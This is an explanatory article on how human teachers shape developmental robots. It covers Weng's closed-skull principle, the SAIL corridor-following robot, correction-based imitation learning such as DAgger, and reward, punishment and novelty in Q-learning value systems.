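# Human teaching of developmental robots: what an external teacher can influence and inspect

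## What a developmental robot is and where its teacher stands

A developmental robot builds its own skills and internal representations through experience after someone switches it on, for tasks its programmer did not know. Developmental robotics, the field that studies these robots, models them on infants. A robot starts with a few reflexes, learns from its own movements and from the people around it, and uses early skills to pick up later ones. The idea is older than the field, and Weng (2003), in *Autonomous Mental Development*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1950 imagined a "child machine" with a simple program and a long education, which he expected to take about as much work as a human child's.

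Juyang Weng, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, developed the idea for robots in a technical report, *The Living Machine Initiative*, in December 1996. In October 2000 Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2000) sent American funding agencies a white paper proposing research on how a brain-like machine, natural or artificial, develops mental skills through its own sensors and effectors. The same seven people made the case in *Science* in January 2001. Their paper, *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, based part of the argument on an experiment with ferrets. When researchers routed the optic nerves of young ferrets into the auditory pathway, the auditory cortex gradually took on a representation normally found in the visual cortex, and the animals learned to do visual tasks with it. Weng and his co-authors concluded that the same developmental principles work for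 both senses. The experiment is good evidence about cortex, but only work with robots can show whether anyone can write a program with the same flexibility.

### Manual and autonomous development

What separates this approach from ordinary engineering is the moment at which the programmer learns of the task. In manual development the task comes first. Weng (2002), in *Developmental learning machine and method*, a patent he applied for in 1998, sets out the usual order of work: an engineer receives a task, analyses it, works out a representation of it, maps that representation onto some computational tool, and then fixes the tool's parameters by hand, by training or by search. Weng and Zhang, in *Developmental Robots*, write the result as

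A = H(Ec, T)

Here A is the finished machine (the "agent"), Ec the operating conditions, such as land or deep water, and T the task. H is the human engineer, treated as a function that turns conditions and a task into a machine. Machine learning may well take place inside this scheme, but the data then only adjust the parameters of the engineer's representation, which stays fixed.

In autonomous development T drops out of the brackets:

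A(0) = H(Ec)

The programmer knows roughly where the robot will work, which is enough to design its body, and writes a developmental program, the fixed program that governs how the robot learns. Time 0 is birth, when this program starts to run. Each moment's experience then changes the robot from A(t − 1) to A(t). In *From Neural Networks to the Brain*, Weng and Hwang have human teachers choose the robot's tasks after birth, based on what the teachers need and how well the robot is doing by then. In MIT Technology Review's *Demo* (2003), Weng contrasted this with a traditional robot, which needs special programming for every new task and acquires data only within limits its programmers set in advance.

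Weng and Hwang give the example of a robot that has to find its way around a city. A programmer working manually decides that the robot needs the concept of a location and sets aside memory nodes that each stand for a place, though he may leave open which node stands for which corner. The author of a developmental program can't do this because he doesn't yet know that the robot will have to navigate. His program has to form clusters of similar sensory input by itself, and no cluster stands only for "location". The robot could therefore drive the route well without any single item in its memory representing that concept. This saves the programmer from having to define the concept, but makes it harder for anyone who later inspects the memory to see which places the robot knows.

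The programmer doesn't know what tasks the robot will learn, but still has a great deal of influence over it. Weng and Hwang allow a developmental program to include anything that is innate in animals. One of their examples is the rooting reflex, in which a newborn turns its head toward a touch on the cheek, even if the touch came from a finger and there is no milk. The programmer also picks the learning method and decides which signals count as pleasant or painful from the first day. The teacher then works with a robot for which all of these choices have already been made.

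Weng and Hwang justify giving up knowledge of the task with a notion they call muddiness. They propose to rate a task on many factors in five groups (external environment, input, internal environment, output and goal) and to multiply the ratings. Chess with symbolic moves rates low in every group, while navigating ordinary human surroundings by camera rates moderate in output and high in the other four. They give no scale for the factors, so the product is more a loose description than a measurement. Their underlying practical argument, which is easier to assess, is that a designer cannot foresee everything a camera will encounter, and that a handmade representation will leave out information that matters once the surroundings change.

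### Sensors, effectors and the closed skull

A robot receives signals through its sensors, such as a camera, a microphone or a button, and acts through its effectors, such as a wheel, an arm or a loudspeaker. Weng and Zhang collect all the sensor signals at time t in a list of numbers x(t) and all the signals to the effectors in another list a(t), and they call the pair g(t) = (x(t), a(t)) the robot's context. After birth, a teacher can influence the robot only through x(t), or through both x(t) and a(t) when the teacher takes hold of a limb or a wheel.

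The internal representation is whatever the robot stores and computes between sensing and acting. Weng counts even the robot's body as part of the external environment, so a technician who replaces a motor has not changed the "brain". He also points out that the representation can be false, as when a robot in front of an apple registers a pear.

A good deal can happen inside without showing. In Weng and Hwang's basic architecture a mapping R takes the recent context l(t) and returns several candidate actions. The value system V, the part that scores possible actions by expected reward, punishment and novelty, then selects one of them:

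V(R(l(t))) = V({p1(t), ..., pk(t)}) = pi(t)

At a Y-shaped junction, R may return a left turn with a score of 0.6 and a right turn with a score of 0.5. A person standing in the corridor sees the robot turn left but cannot tell from that one turn how close the two scores were.

Weng closes this middle part to the teacher after the robot's birth. Michigan State University's *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on his work, lists a closed skull and a program that is not specific to any task as the two hallmarks of autonomous development. The closed skull means that the teacher may not take parts out of the "brain", assign them roles, train them separately and link them up again by hand. The teacher has access only to the brain's two ends, the sensors and the effectors.

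Weng and Hwang defend the rule by comparing the teacher to a mother. They argue that if a mother had to see and understand the representation in her child's brain before she could teach the child anything, teaching would be too hard for her. Mothers do teach their children, so teaching cannot require this. Weng and Hwang add that once people know a robot's task, a closed brain keeps them from building the representation for it by hand, which would amount to manual development.

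The comparison with a mother does not fully support the rule, because it shows that a teacher can manage without seeing inside the learner's brain, not that seeing inside does harm. A mother has no way to look, whereas a roboticist can open the robot's files. Weng and Hwang write at one point that development "should not require" the programmer to examine or alter the representation, but some pages later their definition of a developmental architecture allows humans no access to the brain after birth. The second claim is much stronger and is the one in dispute.

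Weng's group tried this on SAIL (Self-organizing, Autonomous, Incremental Learner), a robot project it began in 1996. SAIL is a human-sized mobile robot with a wheeled base, a six-joint arm, a turning neck, two cameras for eyes and a wireless microphone. Weng and Zhang describe 28 sensors that register contact at the bumper, arm, neck and eyes, and another four that measure pressure on the torso. A teacher can talk to the robot, show it things, push it, and press a button marked "good" or one marked "bad". The wheels yield when the robot is pushed, and the group used this to train it to follow corridors. The main computer, a two-processor PC with 512 megabytes of memory, updated what the robot had learned while the robot was acting, but the design of the developmental program stayed fixed from birth.

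### Eight types of learning

The usual division of machine learning into supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning is too coarse for a robot like this, because a single lesson can mix them from one second to the next. Weng and Hwang classify each instant of learning by three yes-or-no features instead:

- i = 1 if a human programmer imposes an internal representation made for the task, and 0 if the robot forms its own;
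- e = 1 if the teacher (or some other teaching mechanism) guides the effector through the desired action, and 0 if the robot moves by itself;
- b = 1 if a biased sensor is active, meaning a sensor whose signals the robot counts as good or bad from birth, and 0 otherwise.

Reading i, e and b as binary digits gives each combination a type number, 4i + 2e + b. If a teacher pushes SAIL towards a wall while holding down the "bad" button, then i = 0, e = 1 and b = 1, so the type number is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

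| Type | Internal state | Effector | Biased sensor | Open to an outside teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (000) | robot's own | robot's own | inactive | yes |
| 1 (001) | robot's own | robot's own | active | yes |
| 2 (010) | robot's own | imposed | inactive | yes |
| 3 (011) | robot's own | imposed | active | yes |
| 4 (100) | imposed | robot's own | inactive | no |
| 5 (101) | imposed | robot's own | active | no |
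| 6 (110) | imposed | imposed | inactive | no |
| 7 (111) | imposed | imposed | active | no |

An outside teacher is a person who has no access to the robot's internals, whether because of the closed-skull rule or for some other reason. For this teacher i is always 0, because imposing a representation requires that access. The other two features can still vary, which leaves four combinations, types 0 to 3. In Weng and Hwang's classification, autonomous development uses these four types, and non-developmental methods fall under types 4 to 7 because someone made at least part of the representation by hand once they knew the task.

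The teacher has at most four types available, and the programmer can leave fewer. A robot without reward buttons or any other biased sensor offers only types 0 and 2. A robot whose joints do not yield to a hand, and which has no other means of guiding them, offers only types 0 and 1. A robot with both limitations offers only type 0. Weng and Zhang note that an outside teacher also cannot guide SAIL's internal effectors, such as the one that selects which part of the camera image to process further. The robot can learn to use these only by reinforcement or by communicative learning.

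Weng and Hwang's label "communicative" can be misleading because it applies to every case with b = 0. It covers a teacher explaining a task in words, but also a robot alone in an empty room, without bumping into anything. The distinction between biased and unbiased sensors refers only to the robot's state at birth. A newborn robot attaches no value to the spoken word "good". After hearing it together with rewards for some weeks, the robot may value it highly, but the microphone is still classed as an unbiased sensor and spoken praise still counts as communicative learning.

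### Programmer, teacher and inspector

Such a robot involves three human roles, programmer, teacher and inspector, and in a small laboratory one person may fill all of them. The programmer works before the robot's birth and corresponds to H in the formula. The teacher works after birth, through the robot's sensors and effectors. The inspector tries to find out what the robot has learned, and need not teach it anything. The inspector may be a buyer, a safety officer, an insurer, or the teacher after a lesson.

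Weng's papers discuss the programmer and the teacher at length but say little about the inspector, as the wording of the closed-skull rule shows. Michigan State University's version and Weng and Zhang's version bar the teacher from the robot's internals, while Weng and Hwang's definition of a developmental architecture bars humans in general. An inspector who reads the robot's memory without changing it therefore breaks Weng and Hwang's rule but arguably keeps the other two. The group's own practice showed signs of such a role. Weng and Zhang describe a graphic interface that let people monitor SAIL's speech learning as it happened. The university's page also predicts that someone will download the learned "brain" from a worn-out robot and load it into a new body, which requires access to everything the robot has stored but doesn't require anyone to interpret or alter it.

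Calling a robot a closed box can mean different things. Sometimes it means that a rule forbids access. SAIL's memory was on a disk array in Weng's own laboratory, and the teacher was kept out of it by a decision about method, which whoever made it could also reverse.

A robot's owner may not have the right to inspect what it has learned. For example, a care home might buy a robot whose maker encrypts the learned contents or keeps them on its own servers. The staff are then outside teachers, while the maker's engineers can open, copy and change everything. The contract and the law determine who may see what, and the staff may be able to ask the maker for a check they cannot carry out themselves.

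Even people with full access to a robot's internal state may learn little from it. When a programmer represents an apple by hand as a name, a weight and a colour, anyone can read the entry. Weng and Zhang expect a developmental robot to hold long lists of numbers that grow out of its pixels and motor signals. In a mature robot, some of these may correspond more closely to things in the world, but they think the robot's representations will never be identical to handmade ones. A complete printout would show which numbers the robot holds, but not what it will do at the next junction. Predicting that requires better methods of interpretation or external tests.

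These conditions can apply to the same robot at once. The care home's staff may have no right to see its memory, and the maker's engineers, who do have that right, may not understand what they find there.

### Robots that learn after delivery

Much robot learning in 2025 and 2026 starts from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Engineers commonly take a network that has already learned from images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Weng's formula H(Ec, T) doesn't describe the result because the recordings may cover hundreds of tasks, and H(Ec) doesn't either because people chose those recordings with tasks in mind. One could write A(0) = H(Ec, D), where D is the recorded data. A robot built this way starts with experience from other robots, whereas Weng's newborn has reflexes but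 no experience.

The two are alike in that nobody decided which part of the network should represent a location, so Weng and Hwang's case against hand-made representations hardly applies here. Michigan State University's stricter wording still excludes the model, or at least the common way of making one, because the closed-skull rule forbids joining a separately trained vision-and-language network to a part that produces movements.

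The larger difference is that, after delivery, a developmental program keeps updating the robot at every moment of its life, whereas the definition of a vision-language-action model doesn't require its weights, the numbers that training sets, to change again. If a person tells a robot running such a model to fetch the red cup, it may do so, but the instruction steers only that action. If the weights stay fixed and the robot keeps no record, it learns nothing from the instruction and will start tomorrow from where it started today. This would not be communicative learning in Weng's sense, which requires the instruction to have a lasting effect on the robot.

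Methods for making a robot's learning last do exist. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) treats continual learning, which it describes as turning experience from deployment into lasting capabilities, as a separate stage after pretraining, supervised training and reinforcement learning. Under data collection, it lists human demonstrations, data that robots gather by themselves, and feedback during interaction. But a survey of methods does not establish that any household robot uses them. This evidence is not enough to classify any particular product of 2025 or 2026 as a developmental robot, and neither is a maker's statement that its robot "learns". One would have to know whether anything stored in the robot changes after delivery, whose actions or words it learned from, and which computer calculated the change.

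SAIL changed on the spot, so the person who had given the lesson could see its effect and try again. A maker can instead collect recordings from its robots, retrain one model on all of them and send the new weights to every robot it has sold. A nurse who guides the robot's arm to the right shelf on Monday has then supplied one recording among many, which the maker may discard. By Friday the robot may behave differently because of lessons given in other care homes, and the nurse cannot tell which. The skull is also no longer closed, at least to the maker, whose engineers can impose a representation made for the task. A type 2 lesson in a care home can therefore end as training of types 4 to 7 in a data centre.

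## Guiding the robot's body and correcting its actions

The most direct way for an outside teacher to teach a robot is to take hold of it and move it. Weng and Hwang call this effector-imposed learning, and it covers types 2 and 3 in their classification. The teacher moves a wheel or an arm through the desired action, without having to describe it in words, and the robot stores that action together with what its sensors register at the same moment. When the robot later encounters a similar scene and nobody is moving it, it repeats the action.

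### Pushing SAIL along a corridor

SAIL learned in this way to drive around the second floor of Michigan State University's Engineering Building. The teacher steered it by pushing on two pressure sensors, one on each of the robot's shoulders. Pushing harder on one side made the wheel on that side turn faster, so a firmer push on the left shoulder steered the robot to the right. About ten times a second, the program took a 30-by-40-pixel image from each of the two cameras, added what it had kept from the last few moments, and linked all this to the heading the teacher was imposing. With a history of three steps, the images came to 30 × 40 × 2 × 3 = 7,200 numbers. The program also received the wheels' current heading, because the views around a corner can look much alike and the heading shows whether the turn has started.

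Weng and Zhang report that after four trips along slightly different paths, the teacher began to let go of SAIL and pushed it only where it needed help. After about ten trips, SAIL could drive along the hallways using only a camera, with no distance sensor. Most of the training was for corners, which took about ten trips each, according to Weng and Hwang, while a straight stretch usually took just one.

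SAIL still made occasional mistakes at five places where wall-high windows let in so much daylight that its fixed-exposure cameras over-saturated. The group's previous robot, which had automatic exposure, made no mistakes there. More pushing would probably not have helped SAIL much at those windows, because an over-exposed image looks much the same whichever way the corridor runs.

Nobody can measure a moving robot's steering error exactly, because there is no record of the perfect heading at each moment. Weng and Hwang therefore trained the program again in simulation, on 3,533 recorded stereo images, and compared its headings with the desired ones on another 3,386. The error was already fairly low after one pass through the training images and fell further with more passes. Both sets of images came from recordings of the lessons, so the test measures how well the program steers in scenes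 like those in the lessons, but not how well it copes after going off course.

### How the program finds the features that matter

A corridor image contains many details irrelevant to steering, such as posters, floor tiles and moving reflections. Weng and Hwang point out that the edge of the floor, which an engineer might program the robot to look for, is often unclear in these corridors or mixed up with the edges of tiles. Their program, incremental hierarchical discriminant regression (IHDR), finds its own features using the teacher's pushes as labels.

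The program first groups similar headings into clusters and labels each image with the cluster its heading belongs to. It then looks for combinations of pixels whose values differ strongly between labels but vary little within each one. Suppose one patch of the image has an average brightness of 80 when the teacher steers left and 160 when the teacher steers straight ahead, with a typical variation of 10 in both cases. The difference is eight times the variation, so the patch is useful. If a patch showing a poster averages 120 and 124, with a variation of 40, the difference is only a tenth of the variation, and the program gives the patch almost no weight.

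The program uses such features to sort the images into a few coarse groups, then sorts each group again in the same way, forming a tree with finer and finer branches. The ends of the branches hold typical scenes, called prototypes, each linked to an action. To steer, the program follows a new image down the tree to the most similar prototype and takes that prototype's action. During a lesson, it adds a new prototype whenever a scene differs enough from the best match, so a single push can be enough to teach something. Search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of branch ends, so going from a thousand ends to a million roughly doubles it. This is how the robot can keep making ten decisions a second as its memory grows.

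The teacher never has to define a corner, but IHDR treats any feature that correlates with the teacher's pushes as relevant. If a red poster hangs at the one corner where the teacher always turns left, the poster distinguishes left turns from other headings as well as the corridor's shape does, and IHDR has no mechanism for favouring the shape.

### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

A teacher who drives a robot well keeps it near the middle of the corridor, so a robot that learns only from good driving gets few examples of what to do when it is almost touching the wall. Once a small error takes it there, its next action is more likely to be wrong because the scene is unfamiliar, and the robot moves even further from what the teacher has shown it.

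Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Their learner has a policy, the rule by which it turns what it senses into action. Let ε be the probability that this policy differs from the teacher's action in the scenes that the teacher visits, and let T be the number of decisions (no longer the task, as in Weng's formula). Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. Then

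J(robot) ≤ J(teacher) + εT²

T appears twice because an error can happen at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, spoil all the steps after it.

For example, a robot might have ε = 0.001 and make ten decisions a second for one minute, so that T = 600. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, its chance of getting through the minute without one is 0.999^600, or about 55%. If it never recovers from its first error, it loses about 149 steps on average, or 15 seconds. The bound is higher, at 0.001 × 600² = 360 steps. The robot reaches this average loss if all its errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 600 steps then means a 60% chance of an error on the first step, which would lose all 600 steps, so the average loss is 0.6 × 600 = 360.

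More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart in the video game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space, and trained a simple controller on the recordings. The controller fell off just as often after training on many laps as after training on a few, because the person's laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover.

### Correcting the robot where it goes wrong

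Their remedy is Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. The teacher first demonstrates the task, and the program trains a policy on the recordings. The robot then runs this policy and makes its own mistakes, while the teacher supplies the right action for each scene it reaches. The program adds these pairs of scene and action to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the program keeps the policy that did best in a test.

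For a policy trained like this, the relevant bound is

J(robot) ≤ J(teacher) + uεT

Here ε is the error rate in the scenes the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost counts disagreements with the teacher, u is at most 1, and the bound in the example is 0.001 × 600 = 0.6 mistaken steps instead of 360. If a wrong action takes five steps to correct, the bound is 3. If the robot drives down a staircase, even a perfect teacher cannot complete the task afterwards, so u can be as large as T and the bound is 360 again.

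The comparison between 360 and 0.6 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage because it assumes the same ε in both cases. A policy that matches the teacher 999 times out of 1,000 in the robot's own scenes must handle many odd positions that never occur in tidy demonstrations.

In the kart game, DAgger used one lap of training per round. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. Ross and colleagues also tried *Super Mario Bros.*, where the teacher was a planning program that jumped over obstacles from a good distance. A controller trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the teacher had never been in. With DAgger, the controller also got stuck during training, but the teacher then supplied the right action for that position, and the controller learned to free itself.

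DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T and a measure of error that is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Training a large neural network does not meet the second condition, and the recent robot experiments below mostly report two to four rounds rather than hundreds. For these experiments, the theory explains why corrections should help but doesn't guarantee a result.

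The original procedure is also awkward with a physical robot, because the teacher has to keep giving correct steering commands that the robot isn't following. Many laboratories therefore use human-gated DAgger, in which the teacher watches and takes over when the robot gets into trouble. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which applies the method to a clothes-folding robot, represents the teacher's decision as a switch set to 0 or 1. When it is set to 1, the person has full control and the program records each scene with the person's action. Once the robot is back in a workable position, the person hands back control. Engineers then add the recordings to the training set and retrain.

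SAIL's teacher did much the same after the fourth trip, about a decade before DAgger was named. However, SAIL learned from each push immediately instead of waiting for the next round of training.

### Corrections in 2025 and 2026

Teachers today usually teleoperate the robot, steering its arms from a distance with a controller, and rarely push its body. In Weng and Hwang's terms, teleoperation still imposes the action on the effector.

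In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught a two-armed robot to fold a cardboard box. Their network had already trained on recordings of 195 tasks, including box folding, but could not fold the box at all. Ten more hours of demonstrations brought it to only 24%, even though the operators followed a strict procedure so they would all fold the same way. The robot seemed to have learned the general course of the task and to fail mainly at small adjustments.

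The operators then let the robot work and took over when it struggled. Each round produced 1 to 1.5 hours of recordings, with the operators in control for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second. In total, they steered the robot for 27 to 41 minutes, compared with ten hours of demonstrations. Allshire and colleagues call these corrections crucial to good performance on the task.

*Recova* (2026) reports that letting people decide when to take over and correct the robot raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5% on tasks including stacking rings, packing a pencil box and handling mahjong tiles. As the robot learned to draw a tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations running at once, people were in control for about six minutes, or 11% of the stations' combined time.

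A fall in how often the teacher takes over is a useful sign of progress, and *DeMaVLA* recommends using it to decide whether to collect more corrections. But a teacher who becomes more patient or less attentive also takes over less often, even if the robot has learned nothing.

*FlowDAgger* (2026) uses corrections to learn how to steer a large pretrained network, which stays frozen. The paper reports results for eight tasks on real robots, with 30 attempts per task before and after correction.

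| Task | Correction episodes | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 5 | 73% | 90% |
| Stacking glassware | 5 | 26% | 76% |
| Pushing a button | 10 | 60% | 73% |
| Moving a slider | 5 | 36% | 66% |
| Pulling a wire | 10 | 40% | 70% |
| Stacking Jenga blocks | 5 | 76% | 86% |
| Packing a toolbox | 10 | 13% | 80% |
| Inserting a plug | 20 | 60% | 72% |

Across the eight tasks, average success rose from 48% to 77% with 70 correction episodes. Retraining the network itself gave an average of 65%. The gains for glassware and the toolbox are far too large to be due to chance, but with 30 attempts, the 12-point gain for the plug could well be.

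Repeated rounds of correction matter most in long tasks. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) started from a policy trained on demonstrations by people wearing sensors and had a robot fold a box and hang up a jacket. The robot completed an average of 6.82% of the work at first, 50.68% after one round of correction and 79.77% after two. The first policy failed so early that it rarely reached the later steps, so the teacher could correct those only after the robot had learned to get past the early ones.

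All of these figures come from developers testing their own methods. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a robot on tasks that included assembling packaging boxes in a factory. The robot had to fold a flat sheet of cardboard, stick on a label and put the box in a crate. In each of two rounds, the team collected 600 attempts without human help and 360 with corrections. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding and at labelling within the ten-minute limit, and the robot completed about twice as many boxes an hour as at the start.

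This improvement can't be attributed to corrections alone, because Amin and colleagues combined them with reinforcement learning, in which the robot also learned from the success or failure of its own attempts. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they used no corrections, and success still rose above 90% after one round of 300 attempts. They think corrections mainly repair large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would be unlikely to find alone. Taking over interrupts the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and occasional interventions can't make the robot faster overall. DAgger's theory doesn't account for these difficulties because it assumes the teacher always supplies the right action.

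When a person takes over from a robot that is going wrong, the recording may include the robot's mistake in the seconds before the takeover. Training the robot to imitate the whole recording would then train it to repeat the mistake. *DeMaVLA* avoids this by recording only while the person is in control. Yet *Pixel-UMI* got better results from complete corrected attempts than from the human parts alone, and Allshire and colleagues did best with a mixture. They took 80% of their training examples from earlier data, 10% from the new corrections and 10% from the rest of the new attempts. Because corrections made up about 30% of the first round's recordings, a minute of correction counted 2.3 times as much in training as a minute of the robot's own work. In the second round, it counted 5.7 times as much.

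Amin and colleagues can keep the whole recording because their network also learns from a label that marks each action as good or poor. The label is based on a second network's estimate of whether the action brought the task closer to completion. Corrections are always labelled "good", which, they acknowledge, assumes that the expert corrected well. An outside teacher has no influence over any of these choices.

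### What a correction leaves open

Corrections shape what the robot does in the scenes it has visited and, through generalisation, in similar ones. A careful teacher keeps the robot out of the most dangerous scenes, so it is never corrected there. For example, the teacher stops the robot a metre before the top of a staircase, which gives it an example for that spot but none for the edge. If someone later bumps a trolley into the robot and it ends up at the edge, its good behaviour a metre away is weak evidence of what it will do.

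A push also doesn't convey the reason for the action. If the teacher pushes the robot left at a corner with a red poster, the push fits both "turn where the corridor bends" and "turn at the poster". Ten more pushes at the same corner would not distinguish between these rules.

Allshire and colleagues met this problem in practice. They had recorded the ten hours of box folding with the robot inside a cage but collected the corrections without one. When they trained on the corrections alone, the policy relied on the difference between the two settings and got worse. Perhaps it learned to make corrective movements when the cage was missing, although the operators had made them because the cardboard was in the wrong position. Adding the robot's own movements from the cage-free sessions would weaken that link, because the training data would then also include ordinary movements without a cage.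 The researchers knew about the cage because they had set up both sessions. A teacher who knows only that the robot has got worse would need probes, which are situations arranged so that the possible cues call for different actions.

A teacher can also give the reason for a correction. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a person annotates each correction with its meaning, and the system learns a correction program from both the movement and the annotation. On a task with a coffee mug, it reached 84% success with eight corrections, while a version of human-gated DAgger that learned only from the movements reached 28% with three times as many. Both results come from the system's developers, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

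## Teaching by reward and punishment

A teacher can often tell whether a robot has done well or badly without being able to guide it through the right action. For example, a teacher can't physically guide how a program interprets a camera image. Huang (2005), in *Developmental Learning with Applications to Attention, Task Transfer and User Presence Detection*, used reward to teach such a skill. The program divided the images from two cameras into six windows and guessed which of five sections of each window's border the road edge crossed. The teacher rewarded or punished each guess but never gave the answer.

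Judging a robot's action is easier than showing it the right one, but gives the robot less information. A teacher who could show the robot the right section would need one lesson for each crossing point. With only a teacher's judgments to go on, a robot that guesses among five equally likely sections without repeating a wrong guess needs three attempts on average.

### What a button press changes

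SAIL's biased sensors include its "good" button, which sends the value 1, and its "bad" button, which sends −1. Pressing either button while the robot is moving by itself is type 1 learning. Weng and Zhang also combined the buttons with guidance when they taught SAIL spoken commands. The trainer first gave the command and made the robot carry it out, and used the buttons only later, when the robot was trying things on its own.

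Huang and Weng, in *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, explain how a press affects later behaviour. For each action it might take in a given scene, the program stores a number Q, its estimate of the reward that will follow. It revises this number by Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

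Here s is the scene, a is the action, r is the reward that follows and s′ is the next scene. The last term is the value of the best action available in s′. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ determines how much future rewards count. Both lie between 0 and 1, and Huang and Weng's simulation used α = 0.8 and γ = 0.9.

Suppose all the values start at 0. The robot turns its neck left, sees a toy and keeps looking at it, and the teacher presses "good". If the lesson ends there, the value of looking rises to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The next time the robot turns left and finds the toy, the value of turning rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576, although the teacher never rewarded the turn itself. Value spreads backwards from the rewarded action to the actions that led to it. To speed up this spread, Huang and Weng's program keeps a short queue of recent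 scenes and updates all of them at every step.

The robot chooses its actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and τ is a setting called temperature, so a higher value makes an action more likely but not certain. If one action has a value of 1 and two others have 0, the robot picks the first 36% of the time at a temperature of 10, but more than 99.9% of the time at 0.1. Huang and Weng started at 10. In Huang's later version, the temperature in each scene starts low, so the robot stares at anything new, then rises to make it explore, and then drops back to 0.1. A teacher who sees the robot repeat an action she has just punished can't tell whether the punishment had no effect or the robot is exploring.

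### The cost of a late reward

With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward that arrives 20 steps after an action counts for 0.9^20, or 12%, of its full value. Huang later used a discount of 0.5, which reduces a reward by about the same amount in three steps.

SAIL took about 200 steps in five minutes when it was learning to turn its neck, so each step lasted about 1.5 seconds and 20 steps lasted about 30 seconds. When it drove along corridors, it made ten decisions a second, so 20 steps lasted two seconds. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay in a person's response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. That is less than one step for the neck but two to eight steps in the corridor, where the intended action would receive 81% of the reward at the shortest delay and 43% at the longest.

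The full reward goes to whatever the robot was doing when the press arrived. If it turned correctly at a corner and then drifted towards the wall, a late "good" rewards the drift more than the turn. A discount closer to 1 doesn't solve this. At 0.99, the action 20 steps back would get 82% of the reward, but every action after it would get at least as much, and the robot would need many more lessons to find out which one mattered. Huang and Weng advise rewarding the robot immediately whenever possible, as animal trainers do.

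### Curiosity and the programmer's weights

The buttons are silent most of the time, and a robot that acted only for reward would have nothing to guide it between presses. Huang and Weng therefore added novelty to the value system. At each step, the program compares what it expected to sense with what it actually senses:

n = √[(1/m) Σ (expected − actual)² / σ²]

The sum runs over all m numbers in the sensory input, and σ is the usual size of the error for each of them. Novelty is 0 if the prediction was exact and 1 if every number was off by its usual amount. The program then combines the three signals:

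total reward = w_p × punishment + w_r × reward + w_n × novelty

The weights add up to 1. Punishment has the largest weight and novelty the smallest, because punishment typically changes an animal's behaviour faster than reward does. The programmer fixes the weights before birth, and the teacher cannot adjust them.

Huang and Weng do not give the weights they used, so this example uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One "good" press in 50 steps then adds an average of 0.3/50 = 0.006 a step. A scene with a constant novelty of 1 adds 0.1 a step, almost 17 times as much. Novelty can therefore easily outweigh the rewards from a teacher who rarely responds, even though it has the smallest weight.

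The average matters less if the teacher responds consistently. If she presses "good" every time the robot does the right thing, that action earns 0.3 each time, more than it would earn from novelty. With these weights, she has to reward at least one instance in three to match a constant novelty of 1. She can also wait, because a fixed scene stops being novel once the robot can predict it. In the simulation, an unrewarded robot had learned to predict all its views after 300 steps and then chose its actions at random.

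Novelty does not fade if the scene keeps changing unpredictably. When Huang and Weng showed a simulated robot a toy in a random position each time, the robot kept staring at it. They then punished staring and rewarded turning right, and eventually the robot almost always turned right.

Huang tested a later version on SAIL itself. After the robot had explored alone for about 200 steps, people moved toys in front of it, and it watched the toys from step 230 to 270. The trainers then punished it twice for staying still, at steps 297 and 298, and once for turning right, at step 315. They rewarded it for turning left at steps 322 and 329. These five presses made the values of staying and turning right negative and the value of turning left positive. This shows that a few well-timed presses can override novelty, but the plotted values come from one of about 50 scenes the robot had stored, so they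 don't show how reliably this happens.

Programmers can also choose what kind of curiosity to build in. Merrick (2010) compared four value systems on a Lego robot and found that seeking novelty, interest or competence led to different patterns of exploration. A teacher pressing the same reward button on two robots that look alike can therefore be competing with different kinds of curiosity.

### How people praise and blame

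Q-learning assumes that a reward refers to what the robot has just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people give rewards this way. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Her world had about 10,000 possible states. The participants could not tell her what to do, but they could send a score between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the score was about that object.

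The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many participants used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants at least once praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Leaving it there is never part of baking a cake, so the praise can only have meant "use this". The program could not process the praise as a suggestion and applied it to Sophie's last action instead, so if she had just turned to face the shelf, she learned to turn to the shelf.

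On average, 69.8% of the participants' messages were positive. Most people gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of their session, before Sophie had learned much. Some told the researchers that they expected her to learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people stopped using blame because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

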